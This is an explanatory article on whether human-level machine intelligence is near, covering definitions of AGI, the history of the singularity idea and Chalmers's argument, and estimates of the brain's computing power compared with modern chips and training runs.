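# Is human-level machine intelligence near? The singularity debate and the hurdles of complexity, thresholds and societal impact

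## What the claim is, and the three hurdles it must clear

Human-level machine intelligence means a machine that can do the range of intellectual tasks people can, about as well as they can. Many writers use "human-level AI" or "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for the same thing. Computer scientists have argued since the 1950s about how far away such a machine is. Some also predict that machines that match people will soon far surpass them, and that change will then become too fast for people to foresee or direct. The supposed point at which this happens is called the singularity.

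### What counts as human level

Definitions differ in how much the machine must be able to do. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, set the bar in its charter at "most economically valuable work". Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the American research organisation RAND, adopt nearly the same standard but concede that it doesn't specify which tasks count or how many make up "most". *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) goes further, defining AGI as a system that can learn and perform almost any intellectual task a person can.

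The same label can be used for both. Expert surveys often ask about "high-level machine intelligence", which Sarma and colleagues describe in one place as machines outperforming people at every task, and in another as machines able to carry out most professions at least as well as a typical person. Survey answers depend heavily on this kind of wording. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for high-level machine intelligence was 69 years earlier than the median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to use the machines.

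Definitions of human-level intelligence also differ on whether physical work counts. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has described AGI as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task that humans can. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that "cognitive" seems to exclude tasks like locomotion. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) exclude such tasks deliberately, because they want to measure a mind rather than the quality of its sensors and limbs. By their standard, a machine could reach human level even if it couldn't lay a brick. A standard based on economically valuable work is harder to meet without hands, since so much of that work is manual.

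Definitions of human-level intelligence also differ in which people they use for comparison. Chalmers (2010), in the philosophical analysis *The Singularity*, uses the average person. Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult. Some recent forecasters set a much higher standard, requiring a machine to match or exceed the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. A scale devised by Morris and colleagues, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises, includes a much lower level, called "emerging", for systems that equal or somewhat exceed an unskilled person. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes that people vary too much for "human-level" to have any clear reference point, and that the phrase is a sociological comparison, useless for a theoretical definition. This is a fair objection to using the term in a theorem, but it matters less for forecasting, because a forecaster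 can name a reference group and use it consistently.

Hendrycks and colleagues did roughly that. They took ten broad abilities from a standard psychological model of human cognition, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, weighted them equally, and adapted tests that psychologists use on people. GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, scored 57%. It got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. Newer models have since overtaken it, but its uneven profile shows that a system can be far better than most people at one ability and far worse at another, so "level" is a loose word for what a machine would reach.

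### Where the singularity idea came from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no ordinary value, as 1/x has none at x = 0. The word entered this debate through Ulam's (1958) obituary, *John von Neumann*, in which he recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the acceleration of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. This is Ulam's paraphrase, and it contains nothing about intelligent machines.

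In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses anyone at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design a better one, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge applied von Neumann's word "singularity" to this explosion, first in a 1983 opinion article and then in a widely read essay, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). The essay remarked that von Neumann appeared to be thinking of normal progress, whereas for Vinge superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity. Vinge thought such intelligence might come from computers alone, but also from large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the human brain.

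Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, popularized the idea in 2005 with *The Singularity is Near*. In his version, people and machines merge. *Three AI Futures*, in Communications of the ACM, treats the merger as a change of mind in his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, but the publisher's description in the sequel attributes that vision to the 2005 book.

Chalmers separates several meanings of "singularity". The loose sense covers any ever-faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. The core sense is Good's intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines. In the strict sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of work by the designers, and the designers themselves run on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the next takes six months, and the whole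 infinite series is over within four years. Chalmers grants that physics forbids a literal infinity, but thinks the process might still go far beyond human ability.

Eden (*The Singularity Controversy*, 2016) found acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence in every careful account of the singularity. Discontinuity is the shakiest of the three. Grout (*The Singularity Isn't Simple! (However We Look at It)*, 2018) suspects that people confuse a break in history with mere uncertainty about it, and argues that if the singularity happened overnight, most of us would probably still wake up the next morning. In 2026, usage has drifted towards the looser sense. In July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that we are now in the singularity, while describing a single exponential curve with no decisive tipping point.

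### Two claims under one word

*Limitations of AI*, an article by Jamilly, Nagle and Ross for the British computing society BCS, describes the singularity as a time when computers are cleverer than us. Many people use the word that way, but it combines the claim that human-level machines are near with the claim that an intelligence explosion will follow, and the two need different evidence.

Either could be true without the other. If engineers reached human level by scanning a brain and simulating it neuron by neuron, that would not by itself set off an explosion because, as Chalmers points out, simulating the brain more accurately would not make it any cleverer. Conversely, a system well below human level overall might be good at designing systems slightly better than itself, and an explosion could begin from there. Chalmers knows of no clear case of such a system but leaves the possibility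 open.

Chalmers's own argument links the two claims, and philosophers have mostly worked from this version since. It uses "AI" in a special sense, for artificial intelligence at least equal to an average human's. "AI+" exceeds the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, stands at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human stands above a mouse. In paraphrase:

1. Absent defeaters, people will before long build AI.
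2. Absent defeaters, AI+ will follow soon after AI.
3. Absent defeaters, AI++ will follow soon after AI+.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI++ before too long.

Two arguments support the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, people will become able to emulate it (simulate its internal processes closely enough to roughly reproduce its behaviour), and the emulation would count as AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers who have foresight should be able to produce it much faster. In *Introduction*, the opening essay to a journal issue of replies, Awret (2012) reports that the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield rejects the emulation argument at the start, holding that the brain does not compute. Chalmers answers objections of this type by noting that the artificial system need not be a conventional computer. The argument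 does not address whether a machine would be conscious or truly understand anything. It uses a purely behavioural measure of intelligence, on the ground that machines that act superintelligently will transform the world whatever goes on inside them.

The second premise depends on the method people first use to create AI. If that method is "extendible", meaning easy to improve, then improving it yields AI+. Ordinary human reproduction is not extendible, but machine learning looks as if it is, because researchers can refine the learning procedure or run it for longer. The AI researcher Drew McDermott, one of the respondents in Awret's collection, doubts that any of the proposed methods is extendible.

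Chalmers bases the third premise on Good's reasoning and on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considers this thesis the most crucial assumption in the argument and the most promising place to attack it.

Chalmers defines a defeater narrowly, so that the qualifier "absent defeaters" does not make his conclusion true by definition. A defeater is something that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using a capacity they have to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war would count, as would an energy shortage, a general loss of interest, or an effective legal ban. If intelligence cannot go much beyond ours, that would not count, because the capacity never existed and a premise of the argument is false. Chalmers thought the most likely defeaters were a lack of will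 and deliberate prevention. When he raised prevention at the West Point military academy, however, the cadets and staff agreed that the American government would not try it, for fear that another country would build such systems first.

The time phrases are just as broad. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so someone could accept every step and still have no reason to expect human-level machines in this decade or the next. Anyone who says such machines are near needs evidence about brains, computers and the pace of research.

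### Brains and networks

A neuron is a nerve cell that receives signals from other cells and sends out its own. It signals with spikes, brief electrical pulses that travel to junctions called synapses. There, each spike makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire.

An artificial neural network is a program loosely modelled on this arrangement, with many simple units, usually in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable "weights", adds up the results and passes a number on. Training means repeatedly feeding the network examples and adjusting the weights so that its outputs improve. A large language model, the type of system behind ChatGPT, is a very big network trained first to predict the next fragment of text and then, usually, to follow instructions and solve problems.

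The likeness to biology is rough. An article on the blog Backreaction (2019) observes that the brain has specialised, unevenly connected regions rather than neat layers that work one after another, and that it does a lot of processing in parallel and in no particular order.

Researchers compare computers with brains by counting arithmetic operations. One FLOP is a single operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of such operations a machine does each second. A model's training compute is the total number of operations used to train it. This total is easy to confuse with a rate, and the difference matters when someone announces that a computer has matched the brain. Such claims usually refer to brain-scale computation, which is the number of operations per second judged enough to do what a brain does.

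### Complexity, thresholds and societal impact

Sceptics have attacked both claims from many directions, and their objections sort fairly well under three hurdles.

The oldest hurdle is complexity, the possibility that a mind is too intricate to build. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, argued along these lines with Mark Greaves in 2011. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* outlines their argument that fast hardware is no use without the right software, which has to come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from duplicating brains, or from building an equivalent from scratch. The first route runs into a "complexity brake", because understanding a natural system gets harder the further one goes. Jamilly and colleagues add a related worry that a computer that cannot organise and develop itself, as a brain does, will stay within the limits of what people can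 design into it. These objections bear on Chalmers's first premise. Much depends on whether people have to understand a mind to build one, since evolution plainly produced minds without any such understanding.

The second hurdle is whether there are thresholds in machine intelligence, and what happens when a machine crosses one. Some skills may be missing until a machine reaches a certain size, or present methods may never produce them, however large the machine grows. There is also the question of whether, past some point, machines can keep making better machines without diminishing returns. That question bears on the second and third premises, and therefore more on the intelligence explosion than on human-level machines.

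The third hurdle is societal impact, since the effects on people might slow or stop the process. Lost jobs, public anger or new laws are defeaters in Chalmers's sense, because they might stop people from building more capable machines. Slow adoption is not a defeater, because it doesn't obstruct research. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the moment when a capability first exists, probably inside one company, from its use in everyday products and from measurable change in the economy or national security. They also sort the disagreements into three questions close to the three hurdles: whether present methods can reach AGI, how fast ability would then grow, and how quickly it would spread. They note that a computer scientist who expects AGI soon and an economist who expects little effect on jobs for decades may both be right.

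## How much computing a human brain does, and whether machines have caught up

A popular way to date human-level machine intelligence is to estimate how many operations per second a brain performs, and then look for the year in which computers will do as many. Kurzweil forecast this way, and so did the roboticist Hans Moravec. The difficulty is that a brain doesn't do arithmetic on decimal numbers, so nobody can simply measure its speed in FLOP/s. People have to convert what neurons do into what computers do, and their conversions run from about 10¹² operations per second to about 10²¹. (10¹² is a 1 followed by 12 zeros, or a million million, and each extra step in the exponent multiplies the number by ten.)

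### Counting spikes

The simplest conversion multiplies the number of neurons by the number of synapses on each, and then by the number of signals that each synapse carries per second. Kurzweil used 10¹¹ neurons, 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per connection per second:

10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second

In an interview with the website Edge around 2001, Kurzweil gave this figure as 20 million billion. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book, he rounded it to 10¹⁶.

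In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) did a similar calculation with different inputs: 5,000 synapses per neuron, 100 signals per second at each synapse, and 5 bits per signal. His calculation gives 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which he stated as 10¹⁷. He thought the true value could not be much higher and might be much lower, because the brain seems very redundant. Large pools of neurons often have to fire together before a signal stands out from the background noise.

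Kurzweil counted calculations and Bostrom counted bits, and neither unit is quite the same as a FLOP. The problem of units is old. In *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, Merkle (1989) thought that the usual measures of computer speed did not suit a brain, and suggested counting synapse operations instead.

Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, avoided some of this difficulty in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task a brain can perform, given the right software, rather than how fast the brain itself runs. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods.

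Carlsmith gives most weight to the "mechanistic" method, which is a more careful version of the synapse count. His reasoning is that a process inside a cell matters to the brain's performance only if it changes the signals that the cell sends to other cells. A model that reproduces the signals can therefore leave out a lot of the biology. He takes 10¹¹ neurons with 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses in total, and assumes that each neuron spikes only 0.1 to 1 times per second. This means that spikes arrive at synapses between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ times per second across the whole brain. He then allows between 1 and 100 FLOP for each arrival. One FLOP is roughly enough for a simple model in which the spike nudges the receiving neuron by some amount, and the rest is a margin for complications. The range is therefore:

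- 10¹³ arrivals × 1 FLOP = 10¹³ FLOP/s at the low end
- 10¹⁵ arrivals × 100 FLOP = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s at the high end

Carlsmith also allows between 100 and 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for computing whether it fires. For 10¹¹ neurons, the total is again 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The top of this range is enough to run a Hodgkin–Huxley model, a set of equations for the electrical currents across a cell's membrane, but he expects many computational neuroscientists to think that so much detail is unnecessary.

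The computing needed for learning is harder to estimate, because nobody knows exactly how the brain learns. Carlsmith thinks it plausibly fits within the same range, partly because some of the processes involved are slow. He also considers signals that don't travel by ordinary spikes and synapses, such as other chemical messengers, local electric fields and signals from cells that aren't neurons. These may well matter to how people think, but he doubts they add much to the total, because they are slower, less precise, less common or less clearly relevant than spikes.

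### Scaling up from the eye

Moravec based his estimate on the retina rather than on spike counts, because a computer could already do the retina's job. The retina is the thin layer of nerve tissue in the eye that does the first stage of visual processing. Assuming that it detects edges and motion, he used the known demands of robot vision programs to estimate its work at 10⁹ calculations per second. He then multiplied this by about 100,000 to cover the whole brain, which gave 10¹⁴ calculations per second.

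Bostrom accepted 10¹⁴ as a plausible lower figure. The gap between that and his own estimate of 10¹⁷ implied that engineers might be able to replace a group of 1,000 neurons with something that needs far less computing than simulating all 1,000. He saw no reason to think the retina was less efficient than the rest of the brain. If anything, he expected it to be more efficient, because evolution has probably had more chance to optimise a low-level task like finding edges.

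But the retina does more than find edges. Carlsmith notes that it can also anticipate motion, signal that something expected is missing and adapt to different lighting. The factor for scaling from the retina to the whole brain is uncertain too. It ranges from 10³ to 10⁶, depending on whether one compares them by mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use, so Moravec's 10⁹ for the retina becomes 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the brain. Researchers have also trained neural networks to predict how the retina's output cells will fire. Running enough of these networks to cover one retina might take 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which scales up to between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰ for the brain. Carlsmith treats this as only weak evidence for a high figure, because the networks may use many more operations than the task requires.

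Carlsmith tried the same approach on the visual cortex, the region that receives signals from the eyes. EfficientNet-B2, a neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, uses about 10⁹ FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images per second, so matching their speed would take about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. In his middle estimate, Carlsmith guesses that fully human performance would take 100 times as much computing, and that this kind of recognition uses between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain's capacity. Dividing 10¹² FLOP/s by those fractions gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶. Other guesses give answers from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷. He calls the inputs "very made-up", but only quite extreme guesses push the result well above 10¹⁷, so he sees the exercise as a mild reason to think that his main range is not far too low.

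### Limits from energy and communication

Physics offers a ceiling of sorts. A brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second. Landauer's principle sets the least energy that any device must spend to erase one bit of information. The minimum is k × T × ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, it comes to roughly 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. So:

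20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ erased bits per second

An ordinary computer erases bits when it does arithmetic. If each FLOP erased one bit, a perfectly efficient computer using as much power as the brain could do about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. With eight-bit numbers, Carlsmith puts the limit at about 10²¹ FLOP/s. With the multiplication circuits that chips use, it drops to about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

This is not a strict upper bound on what a machine would need. The brain may do something unlike arithmetic, and in theory a device can run very long computations while erasing hardly any bits. A process that uses little energy in the brain could therefore take many FLOPs to imitate. Several experts nonetheless told Carlsmith they were confident that the brain's useful computation falls far below the limit, and he thinks a machine is unlikely to need more than the limit.

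Carlsmith's fourth method looks at how fast information moves around the brain. A computer's processors sit idle if communication is too slow, so its communication speed can be used to estimate roughly how much computing power is worth giving it. AI Impacts estimated that signals in the brain cross between 2 × 10¹³ and 6 × 10¹⁴ connections per second. Eight leading supercomputers had about 500 to 600 FLOP/s of computing power for each connection crossed per second. If the brain had the same ratio, its total would be 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Paul Christiano, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy, made a looser comparison with a single Nvidia V100 chip, which would suggest 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less. Carlsmith did not vet either estimate, and it is unclear why a brain should have the same ratio of communication to computing power as a supercomputer.

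Carlsmith concludes from all four methods that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is probably enough to match the brain. He gives less than a 10% chance that matching it takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. He isn't a neuroscientist, and he warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards lower figures.

### Why the answers differ, and the case for a much higher one

Estimates of the brain's computing power agree less closely than Hutter (2012) suggested, and some of the agreement is luck. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, he wrote that different estimates consistently point to between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Kurzweil assumed 200 signals per second, while Carlsmith assumes at most one. Using Carlsmith's firing rates in Kurzweil's calculation gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, between 200 and 2,000 times less than Kurzweil's estimate. Their final estimates are similar because Carlsmith allows for more synapses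 and more computation at each one.

A larger disagreement is about what happens inside a neuron. In the simplest models, a neuron adds up its inputs and fires if the total is high enough. Real neurons receive most of their inputs on dendrites, branching fibres that can produce electrical spikes of their own. A branch can therefore combine its inputs in complicated ways before anything reaches the cell body. In 2020, Albert Gidon and colleagues reported that dendrites of neurons in the human cortex could in principle compute "exclusive or", a function that is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had proved in 1969 that the perceptron, an early artificial neuron, could not learn this function, as Buttazzo (2023) recounts in *Rise of artificial general intelligence*.

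If one dendrite can do what a whole artificial neuron can't, treating each biological neuron as equivalent to one artificial unit underestimates how much computing the brain does. David Beniaguev and colleagues tested this by training a neural network to imitate a detailed simulation of a single cortical neuron, and needed five to eight layers to do it well. Carlsmith estimates that running a network like that for every neuron in the brain could take about 10²¹ FLOP/s.

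Another method also gives about 10²¹ FLOP/s. It assumes that every neuron works like a small convolutional network, a type of neural network that passes filters over its input, and adds up the work of all the filters and connections. About three-quarters of the brain's 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the head. Most of these are tiny granule cells, which feed signals to about 100 million much larger Purkinje cells, which can have 100,000 synapses each. A granule cell with four dendrites, three branches on each and five time steps needs a filter with 4 × 3 × 5 = 60 entries, and a Purkinje cell needs one with tens of thousands. The estimate leaves out the proteins and genes that adjust a neuron's behaviour over minutes and hours, so on this view the real figure is higher.

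A neuron is more complicated than a unit in an artificial network, but a machine may not need to reproduce that complexity to do the neuron's job. Carlsmith uses a computer chip to show how counting parts can lead to an overestimate. Nvidia's V100 has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and runs at about 10⁹ clock cycles per second. Counting one FLOP per transistor per cycle gives 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times the chip's actual rate of about 10¹⁴. Most of the transistors contribute to an operation without each performing one, and the same may be true of the parts of a neuron.

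Part of the filter calculation's 10²¹ comes from the choice of convolution, because brain simulators can follow the spread of charge through a neuron with approximations that need much less computation. The figure is also hard to reconcile with the energy limit. If it were correct, a physically perfect eight-bit computer could only just match the brain's work on the same 20 watts. This is possible, since the brain need not work like such a computer, but evolution would have had to come remarkably close to the best that physics allows, or to have found a way of computing that is inefficient to imitate with FLOPs.

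Other considerations point below Carlsmith's range. Groups of neurons often behave in simple, repetitive ways, and when they do, there is no need to model each one separately. The brain also evolved with slow, unreliable parts inside a small skull and could never be redesigned from scratch, so it may compute inefficiently. Carlsmith finds these considerations more persuasive than the ones that point above 10¹⁷, though he notes that it is generally easier to show that some amount of computing is enough than to show that it is required. His 10¹⁵ is a sensible central figure, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction.

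### Memory instead of speed

A computer that imitates a brain also has to store the brain's connections, and the engineer Giorgio Buttazzo based a forecast on this requirement. *Artificial Consciousness* (Buttazzo, 2001) assumes 10¹² neurons with 1,000 synapses each, or 10¹⁵ synapses in all. An artificial network can represent each synapse with a four-byte number, so the synapses need 4 × 10¹⁵ bytes, or 4 million gigabytes. The state of the neurons takes another million gigabytes, which brings the total to 5 million. An earlier version, *Can a Machine Ever Become Self-aware?* (Buttazzo, 2000), allowed 8 million gigabytes in total.

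The memory of a typical personal computer had grown tenfold every four years since 1980. Buttazzo fitted a formula to the trend:

year = 1966 + 4 × log₁₀(bytes)

This gives 2029 for 5 million gigabytes, and the larger allowance of 8 million moves the date by less than a year. A tenfold error in the number of neurons, about the size of Buttazzo's, moves it by only four years. He was estimating when machines would meet a precondition for self-awareness rather than for intelligence, and he stressed that enough memory would be necessary but not sufficient.

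The formula greatly overestimated the growth of computer memory. It implies that a typical personal computer in 2026 has a million gigabytes of memory, but typical machines have 16 or 32, which the formula predicted for 2007 or 2008. When Buttazzo returned to the question in 2023, he again estimated around 2030, this time by extrapolating the progress of AI in general. He added that technical weaknesses and regulation could delay the event until 2040 or 2050.

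El Capitan, however, an American supercomputer that was the fastest in the world in 2025, has about 5.4 million gigabytes of memory, slightly more than Buttazzo's requirement.

### What today's machines can do

Supercomputers passed most of the proposed estimates of the brain's computing power some time ago. In 1998, Bostrom correctly predicted that the fastest supercomputer would reach 10¹⁴ operations per second between 2004 and 2008, and 10¹⁷ between about 2015 and 2024. IBM's BlueGene/L passed 10¹⁴ in 2005, and its Summit passed 10¹⁷ in 2018. IBM's Roadrunner passed Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵ in 2008. In June 2025, El Capitan led the world ranking with about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, about 1,700 times Carlsmith's figure.

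Single chips have caught up since then. Nvidia's H100, which AI companies bought in huge numbers from 2023, does about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at its peak on 16-bit numbers, though it draws about 35 times as much power as a brain. In 2012 Hutter expected a single computer to match the brain in 20 to 30 years. By his own estimate of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, a server with eight H100s did so after 11 years. Nvidia rates Rubin, its chip for 2026, at up to 5 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, but on four-bit numbers, which can take only 16 values each. Nobody knows how much precision the brain needs, so whether to count such coarse arithmetic is a matter of judgement.

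The biggest computers for AI are data centres that link many chips. In 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI had about 200,000 H100-class chips at its Colossus site in Memphis, with a combined peak of around 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. That would equal 200,000 brains if a brain needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, 2,000 brains if it needs 10¹⁷, or a fifth of a brain if it needs 10²¹.

These comparisons make the chips look closer to the brain than they are, because they leave out memory. Bostrom expected speed to be the bottleneck, reasoning that computers had always had about one byte of memory for each operation per second. AI chips now have far less. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, which is less than a ten-thousandth of a byte per FLOP/s. Even if a brain has only 10¹⁴ synapses and each needs a single byte, it would take 1,250 H100s to hold them. With Buttazzo's figures, it would take more than 60,000. Brain modellers have already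 run into this limit. Eugene Izhikevich, who built a large brain simulation, said he lacked room for 10,000 terabytes of synaptic weights, so his program had to regenerate the brain's anatomy at every time step.

Kurzweil's best-known hardware forecast was that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In his 2005 appendix, he expected this around 2023, while a timeline of his predictions in the German magazine Computerwoche puts it in 2020. By Carlsmith's figures, a V100 GPU cost about $10,000 in 2020 and did up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so 10¹⁵ FLOP/s cost about $100,000. The H100 lowered the price of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to roughly $30,000. At that rate, $1,000 buys about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, some 300 times less than Kurzweil predicted.

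Consumer hardware comes closer. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that went on sale in late 2022 for $1,599, has an advertised peak of about 1.3 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on eight-bit numbers, counting multiplications by zero that the card can skip. That is about 8 × 10¹⁴ per $1,000, or about a twelfth of what Kurzweil predicted. On 16-bit numbers, without counting skipped multiplications, the figure is about a hundredth of his prediction. If the brain performs Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ operations per second rather than Kurzweil's 10¹⁶, the $1,000 brain could be said to have nearly arrived on schedule, but only by the more generous count and ignoring memory. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* records a still-open forecast of his that $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ computations per second in the early 2030s.

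### The computation in an upbringing

Enough computing power to run a brain-sized program may not be enough to produce one. In machine learning, training produces the program, and it takes far more computation than a single use of the finished network. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label a picture. Training it took about 10¹⁹ FLOP, a billion times more.

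A person also needs a long period of learning, and the estimates of brain speed make it possible to put a number on it. A brain learns while it runs, so the computation in an upbringing is the brain's speed multiplied by the time. There are about 10⁹ seconds in 32 years, which covers childhood and youth with some room to spare:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, used a calculation of this kind as one of several reference points in a forecast of when AI would arrive.

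OpenAI trained GPT-3, its language model of 2020, with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, or a third of this amount. The research group Epoch AI estimates about 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 in 2023, and about 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025. These are 20 and 500 upbringings respectively. Developers seldom publish the figure for their newest models, but the leading ones of late 2026 have probably used more. The comparison depends heavily on which estimate of the brain one believes:

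| Computation needed to match a brain (FLOP/s) | H100 chips needed, by speed alone | Computation in an upbringing (FLOP) | Upbringings in Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | a hundredth of one | 10²² | 50,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 1 | 10²⁴ | 500 |
| 10¹⁷ | 100 | 10²⁶ | 5 |
| 10²¹ | 1 million | 10³⁰ | one two-thousandth |

For any figure in Carlsmith's main range, the largest training runs had used more computation than a human upbringing by 2025. Yet GPT-4, trained with 20 times the computation of an upbringing at the central estimate, could not do everything a 30-year-old can. One possible reason is that the central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is too low. Another is that people learn much more from each example than today's networks do. The figure of 10²⁴ FLOP for an upbringing also covers only the computation done after birth. A newborn's brain already has a structure that evolved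 over hundreds of millions of years, while a neural network begins training with random weights.

### Why parity is not enough

Carlsmith compares his task to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge you have ever seen is made of steel. You might work out that 100,000 bricks could do what the steel does. You would then know that 100,000 bricks are enough, but not whether fewer would do, because somebody may think of a better design. You would also still have to work out how to assemble the bricks into a bridge.

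The minimum computation needed may well be lower for machines than for brains. A language model does about two FLOP per active weight for each fragment of text it produces. With 100 billion active weights and 50 fragments per second, it runs at 10¹³ FLOP/s, the bottom of Carlsmith's range. Models of roughly that size can write working programs and hold conversations on almost any subject. They don't do everything a brain does, but their abilities make it hard to argue that every intellectual task requires all of a brain's computation.

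The history of supercomputers shows that speed isn't enough. Roadrunner reached 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 2008, but no human-level machine followed, because nobody knew what program to run on it. Kurzweil conceded in his Edge interview that without the right software, a computer as powerful as the brain would be just "an extremely fast calculator". He expected the software to come from studying the brain.

Hardware still matters. Moravec argued that computer power determined how fast AI advanced, and the rise of neural networks partly supports him. Researchers had a powerful training method, backpropagation, by 1986, but struggled for years to train networks with more than a few layers. Buttazzo attributes the breakthrough of the following decades partly to better theory and more data, and partly to graphics chips, which became cheap and flexible enough to use around 2006. Faster chips let researchers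 test ideas they could not have tested before. Bostrom had anticipated such a delay, writing that AI researchers might have to wait up to ten years after the first brain-scale supercomputer before they had such a machine to experiment with.

Lack of raw speed is now a weak reason for thinking that human-level machines are far away. Anyone who relies on it has to defend an estimate of the brain's computing of around 10²¹ FLOP/s or more, and even 10²¹ is only about five times the peak of Colossus in 2025. But speed alone is not enough, and a sceptic can accept all these figures and still doubt that anyone knows how to use 10¹⁵ operations per second to produce a mind.

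## Whether the brain's parallel, self-organising way of working matters

One reason to doubt that human-level machine intelligence is near is that brains and computers work so differently. A conventional computer follows instructions that people wrote, very fast and mostly one after another. A brain has billions of slow units working at once. Nobody programs them or designs their wiring, which develops through growth and experience. If intelligence depends on working this way, making conventional computers faster will not produce it.

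Jamilly and colleagues base their worry about the limits of design on a comparison between computers and newborns, who can do almost nothing but can learn almost anything, and who grow new links between neurons as they learn. They write that a computer cannot grow new hardware or deal with new concepts, "at least for now". They also want a self-organising system to need no external power or technical support, but people would fail this test because they need food and medical care.

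A synapse contains several hundred kinds of protein, and in the 2011 essay *Brain vs. Machine* the Cambridge physiologist Dennis Bray calls it fatuous to represent one with a single line of code. He argues that any computer network, however large and fast, will be "just another electric doll" without something equivalent to development and learning.

In *Nature* in 2012, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, thought that researchers had got stuck by modelling brains on computers and computers on brains. He worried that Alan Turing's theory of computation, which began with a person calculating on paper, was too narrow for animals, whose actions change what they must respond to next. By contrast, Hassabis, also writing in *Nature* that year, wanted AI researchers to copy the brain's algorithms more closely. Steve Furber, a designer of the ARM processor, went further in a lecture that BCS's *Computers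 and brains* (2015) summarises. He argued that all discussion of machine intelligence and the singularity is specious until people understand natural intelligence.

### The hundred-step argument

In the early 1980s, Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard of the University of Rochester worked out what the slowness of neurons implies. Feldman, Fanty and colleagues (1987), in *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks*, give the numbers. People can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second. A neuron needs a few milliseconds to respond. Taking five:

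500 milliseconds ÷ 5 milliseconds per step = 100 steps

The brain recognises a picture in about a hundred steps, while the best AI programs of the time took millions and were much less general. To do this, the brain must get a huge amount done in each step.

The same timing means that one neuron can send another only a few bits of information. It can't send anything as complex as a description of a face, so the knowledge has to be in the pattern of connections. This is why researchers call such models "connectionist". The number of neurons also limits which methods the brain could use. Each retina has more than a million output cells, so a method that needed a separate unit for every pair of them would use 10¹² units, ten times the number of neurons in the brain.

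Feldman and colleagues illustrate parallel working with the Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that seems to flip between two orientations. Their network has 26 units joined by 138 links. Units excite each other if they fit the same reading of the drawing and inhibit each other if they contradict each other. All the units adjust together until the network settles on one reading, much as every corner of the cube seems to flip at once.

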